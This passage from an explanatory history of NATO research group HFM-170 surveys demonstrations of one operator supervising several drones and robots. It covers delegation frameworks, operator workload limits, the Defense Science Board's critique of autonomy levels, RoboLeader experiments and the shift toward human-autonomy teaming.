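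| Country | Subjects of its demonstrations |
|---|---|
| Canada | Multi-crew control of one aircraft; collision avoidance and formation control; a supervisory control project called OmniSense |
| France | Working with a swarm of drones; sharing authority between people and automation |
| Germany | An assistant for helicopter crews who work with drones |
| Netherlands | Finding the source of a sound through a remote vehicle |
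| Portugal | Distributing the work of controlling several drones among operators |
| Sweden | Switching between tasks with several ground vehicles; supervising ground vehicles on reconnaissance |
| United Kingdom | Managing missions from the air |
| United States | Control of several aircraft (MUSCIT); delegation to several vehicles (DELCON); a software agent that leads ground robots (RoboLeader); control of uncrewed boats |

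The host of each demonstration stated how much collaboration it wanted in planning, running and analysing the work, and the other countries said how interested they were. The default was no collaboration. The next level was coordination, which meant sharing information and schedules or coming to watch. In cooperation, countries designed similar demonstrations so that they could learn more from each other's results. Full collaboration meant pooling resources for a joint demonstration.

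The Netherlands and the United States ran the only fully joint project, a demonstration with one remote vehicle rather than several. It compared two ways for the operator to locate a sound through the vehicle: three-dimensional audio that followed the operator's head movements, and a directional microphone steered with a joystick.

The lower levels of collaboration were still useful. Members met about every six months for three years, usually around a demonstration in the host country. Many of these demonstrations were live tests with vehicles in the air, on the ground or on water. Visitors could see a control station in use and question the people who had built it. But because each country pursued its own research, the group ended up with 15 separate projects rather than repeated trials of one experiment.

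### Describing who does what

With such a mixed collection, the group needed a common way to describe how each system divided the work. It came up with several candidate frameworks, which it described in chapter 2 of its report. Chris Miller and Gilles Coppin also gave a keynote on these frameworks, "Cheaper by the Dozen", at the group's closing workshop in Prague in May 2012, according to the programme in the NATO Science and Technology Organization's *Supervisory Control of Multiple Uninhabited Systems* (2012).

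A single level of automation describes a whole system poorly, because one drone can be at different levels for different tasks at the same time. A level also doesn't show how large the task is. An autopilot that holds one aircraft's height and a program that moves forty aircraft around a province could both be at level 7.

The framework therefore describes delegation along three dimensions:

- Authority is what the automation may do without permission, which is roughly what the ten-step scale measures.
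- Abstraction is how general the instruction is. "Turn to heading 270" leaves the machine almost nothing to work out, while "find the convoy" leaves it nearly everything.
- Aggregation is how much equipment one instruction covers, such as a camera, an aircraft or a group of four aircraft.

An operator who tells four drones to search a valley, but to ask before following anything out of it, has given an instruction that is high in abstraction and aggregation but limited in authority. Separating these properties is useful when one person controls several vehicles, because the operator has to give fewer and broader instructions but can still keep some important decisions.

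The group also plotted how much attention systems require against the scope of what they do. A lift shows why both measures are necessary. If a passenger spends two seconds pressing a button and the ride takes another 38, the lift requires attention only 5% of the time, but all it can do is go up and down a shaft. A reconnaissance drone that requires its operator's attention a fifth of the time can do far more.

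Attention also limits the number of vehicles. If each vehicle needs the operator for a time *I* and can then manage alone for a time *N*, one operator can handle at most

number of vehicles = (*N* + *I*)/*I*

If each vehicle needs 30 seconds of attention (*I*) and can then run alone for two minutes, one operator can supervise at most five. If the operator also needs ten seconds to remember what each vehicle was doing, *I* rises to 40 seconds and the limit falls to four. Both figures assume that the vehicles need attention one at a time, but in practice some will need it at the same time.

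More autonomy lengthens *N*, but it can also lengthen *I*, because an operator who returns to a drone after ten minutes has to find out what it decided in the meantime. If that takes two minutes, the limit is six vehicles, only one more than before, even though the drone can now manage alone for five times as long.

### The Defense Science Board's case against levels

The Defense Science Board criticized "levels of autonomy" more strongly in its July 2012 report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*. The board, an independent committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, had reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies on these levels and recommended that the department abandon the idea.

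The board objected that levels draw attention to the computer instead of to how the computer and its operator work together. It thought they also wrongly suggest that machine intelligence comes in separate grades and that a vehicle can stay at one grade for a whole mission. The board also thought that developers who used the levels as a roadmap had added individual functions without making the whole system better at coping with trouble.

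In place of levels, the board proposed looking at each design in three ways. One is by the user's place in the chain of command, since a vehicle operator, a team leader and a mission commander need help with different things. Another is by phase of the mission, because a good division of labour for the flight out may be a bad one when the weather changes or a new target appears. The last is by the compromises that the design makes:

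| Compromise | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Best results in expected situations, or resilience in unexpected ones | The automation becomes brittle |
| Efficient planning, or thorough planning | The system gets stuck with a wrong plan |
| Central control, or distributed control | Coordination becomes expensive |
| A local view, or a global one | Users get too much data and decide more slowly |
| Short-term goals, or long-term ones | Collaboration breaks down |

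According to the Defense Science Board, designers make these compromises whether they mean to or not, and overlooked ones can lead to higher staffing costs, avoidable civilian harm and accidents that investigators blame on "human error".

The criticism is strong against scales that rank whole vehicles, such as the autonomous control levels in HFM-078, but weaker against the ten-step scale, which Parasuraman and colleagues meant designers to apply to one function at a time. A designer could avoid much of the problem by listing a level for every function in every phase. That list would be long, but so is the board's alternative, which helps a design team identify the decisions it has to make but doesn't show how to make them. The board offered its framework only as a starting point.

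More encouragingly for HFM-170, the board found that the armed forces weren't making full use of automation that already worked, such as automatic take-off and landing, route planning and returning to base after losing contact. It believed that with better design, existing technology should let one person operate several vehicles during many types of mission, or at least during large parts of them.

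### A helicopter commander's assistant

The German, American air force and American army demonstrations took three different approaches to helping a supervisor.

Axel Schulte's group in Germany worked with helicopter commanders, who already have a demanding job. In a simulator, the commander of a transport helicopter had to manage the mission, work with the pilot and direct simulated drones that scouted the route ahead. Schulte's earlier experiment with attack aircrew had shown how much work a few drones could add, even when each could plan for itself, so this project gave the commander an assistant.

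The assistant redistributed tasks using a model of the commander's workload combined with measurements taken during the flight. It was supposed to intervene as little as possible. It would first point out an urgent task that the commander seemed to have missed, then simplify the situation if the commander was overloaded, and take over a task only when that wasn't enough.

This approach is attractive because overloaded people often don't notice that they need help. However, it depends on an accurate estimate of workload. If the assistant overestimates the commander's workload, it takes away tasks that were keeping them informed, and it fails to help when they most need it if its estimate is too low. A commander can look calm in either case. The project received the Prague workshop's award for scientific achievement.

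### Several aircraft in flight

The US Air Force's Multi-UAV Supervisory Control Interface Technology (MUSCIT) project first tested the control of several aircraft in a simulator, then demonstrated it in flight. It won the Prague award for near-term impact.

MUSCIT left the division of labour to the operator instead of estimating how busy the operator was. The operator could let an aircraft run by itself and take control again when there was time or when it seemed necessary. Hendrik-Jan van Veen of TNO, who wrote the workshop's evaluation for the NATO Science and Technology Organization, called this principle "let it go briefly".

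The operator of such a system always knows who reassigned a task, unlike the operator of a system that reassigns tasks by itself. But the operator also has to notice which aircraft needs help, which is hard for someone absorbed in another task. HFM-078 had reported that people answered chat messages when they should have been redirecting missiles.

Flying real aircraft involves radio delays, weather and equipment faults that a simulator may leave out. A successful flight is good evidence that the control station and the aircraft work together, but weaker evidence about rare mistakes. Flying is expensive, so demonstrations tend to be short, and an operator who misses one warning in a hundred may well miss none in that time.

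### RoboLeader's three experiments

RoboLeader was a software agent that coordinated a team of simulated ground robots and worked out new routes as the situation changed. The operator dealt with RoboLeader rather than directly with the robots. Jessie Chen and Michael Barnes developed the idea at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, which had also reviewed earlier research on the advantages and limits of supervising unmanned vehicles.

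In the first experiment, participants looked for targets with four or eight robots, and with or without RoboLeader. Those with eight robots found fewer targets and had worse situation awareness. RoboLeader shortened the missions, but it did not significantly improve target detection. This makes sense, since RoboLeader could take over the route planning, but participants still had to search the robots' video for targets, and eight robots produced twice as much video as four.

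RoboLeader gave perfect advice in that experiment. In the next one, Chen and Barnes deliberately reduced its reliability to either 90% or 60%. For some participants it tended to recommend unnecessary route changes (false alarms), and for others it tended to miss necessary ones. The type of error affected how well people found targets, edited routes and kept track of the situation.

A single reliability figure is therefore not enough to predict how well an operator will do, because two agents that are both right 90% of the time can create quite different work. An operator who gets frequent false alarms has to check each recommendation, whereas one whose agent misses things has to keep watching the map for anything it failed to report.

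In the third experiment, participants used the robots to surround a moving target, with manual control or with partly or fully automated planning. They performed better and had a lower workload with either form of automation than with manual control. Frequent video game players understood the situation better, and people with better spatial ability spotted more targets in a secondary task. The number of robots one person can supervise therefore depends partly on the person, so an armed force that sets a fixed ratio would have to select or train its operators for it.

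The three experiments are the group's best evidence on how many vehicles one operator can supervise, because they compared conditions directly. But they used simulated robots, which encounter problems such as getting stuck in a ditch only if a programmer has included them. Real robots would probably need more attention.

### What the demonstrations could show

The demonstrations appeared together for the first time at Prague. The programme had 13, because Sweden presented its two jointly and one of the three Canadian projects was absent. Van Veen sorted them by when and on what basis somebody decided who would do what.

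Many projects, including RoboLeader, assigned some types of task to the operator and others to the machine. In one French project and the Portuguese one, people decided this division while preparing the mission. MUSCIT, the American boat project, and the German assistant allowed it to change during the mission, depending on how much the operator could handle.

The more important finding was that the researchers had rarely chosen these arrangements systematically. In the evaluation for the NATO Science and Technology Organization, van Veen concluded that each project contained implicit decisions about how to divide control, and that designers needed models to connect these decisions with cost, performance, reliability and user acceptance. HFM-078 had acknowledged much the same gap five years earlier, when it reported that there was no integrated theory.

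Van Veen called the idea of bringing the demonstrations together "brilliant". Van Veen worked for the same organisation as van Breda, one of the workshop's two chairs, which may partly explain the praise. The criticism is more convincing because it comes from a friendly reviewer.

The demonstrations show that one person can supervise several vehicles under some conditions, but they can't establish how many. The projects used different vehicles, tasks and control stations. Some were formal laboratory comparisons, while others tried out new ideas or brought together decades of work. If an operator does well with four robots in one project and badly with three drones in another, any of these differences could be the cause. To separate them, several laboratories would have had to run the same task with the same measures and change one thing at a time. The group managed that kind of collaboration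 only once, on a different subject.

All 13 projects also took the operator's point of view and dealt with moving vehicles or observation. Van Veen pointed out that none covered weapons or target designation, and that soldiers might encounter vehicles, or whole swarms, controlled by someone far away. These are serious omissions. HFM-078 had been firmest about human control over force, but its successor's demonstrations did not test whether one operator supervising several vehicles could exercise that control properly.

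After HFM-170, the US Air Force was still seeking the ability for one operator to control several aircraft at once (Air Force Research Laboratory, 2015).

### From supervision to teaming

About fifty researchers came to Prague, and three discussion groups collected so many research priorities that participants didn't try to rank them. Coppin arranged the priorities around the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, in four blocks: people, architecture, automation and interaction.

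Many of the ideas were about what information the person and the machine should have about each other. A commander needs to know whether an automated fuel convoy can finish its journey, and a decision aid works better if it can estimate what the commander already knows about the mission. Participants also wanted communication in natural language, mutual trust between people and machines, and vehicles that could respond sensibly to soldiers and villagers they met. Some expected live video from billions of mobile phones to replace some drone observation.

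Van Veen thought "supervisory control" was becoming the wrong term, since it implies a hierarchy in which one side only gives instructions. The NATO Science and Technology Organization proceedings recommend studying how people and automated processes affect each other, whether or not the process runs in an uninhabited vehicle. They also call for human factors specialists and computer scientists to work more closely together, and perhaps for the fields to merge. Van Veen still wanted the automation to operate under "user sovereignty", meaning that people and automation would influence each other but the person would keep the final say.

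The RTO's successor, the STO, took up this approach under the name of human-autonomy teaming, which was the subject of the panel's HFM-300 symposium in Portsmouth, England, in October 2018. In such a team, the person and the machine share a goal, keep each other informed and adjust who does what as they work. The German assistant had already done some of this by responding to the commander's workload.

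When the machine also monitors the person, "teaming" describes the system better than "supervision" does. But the word can mislead, because human teammates share responsibility for what they do together and can explain their actions afterwards. If a drone and its operator attack the wrong vehicle, only the operator can explain the attack and be held responsible for it.
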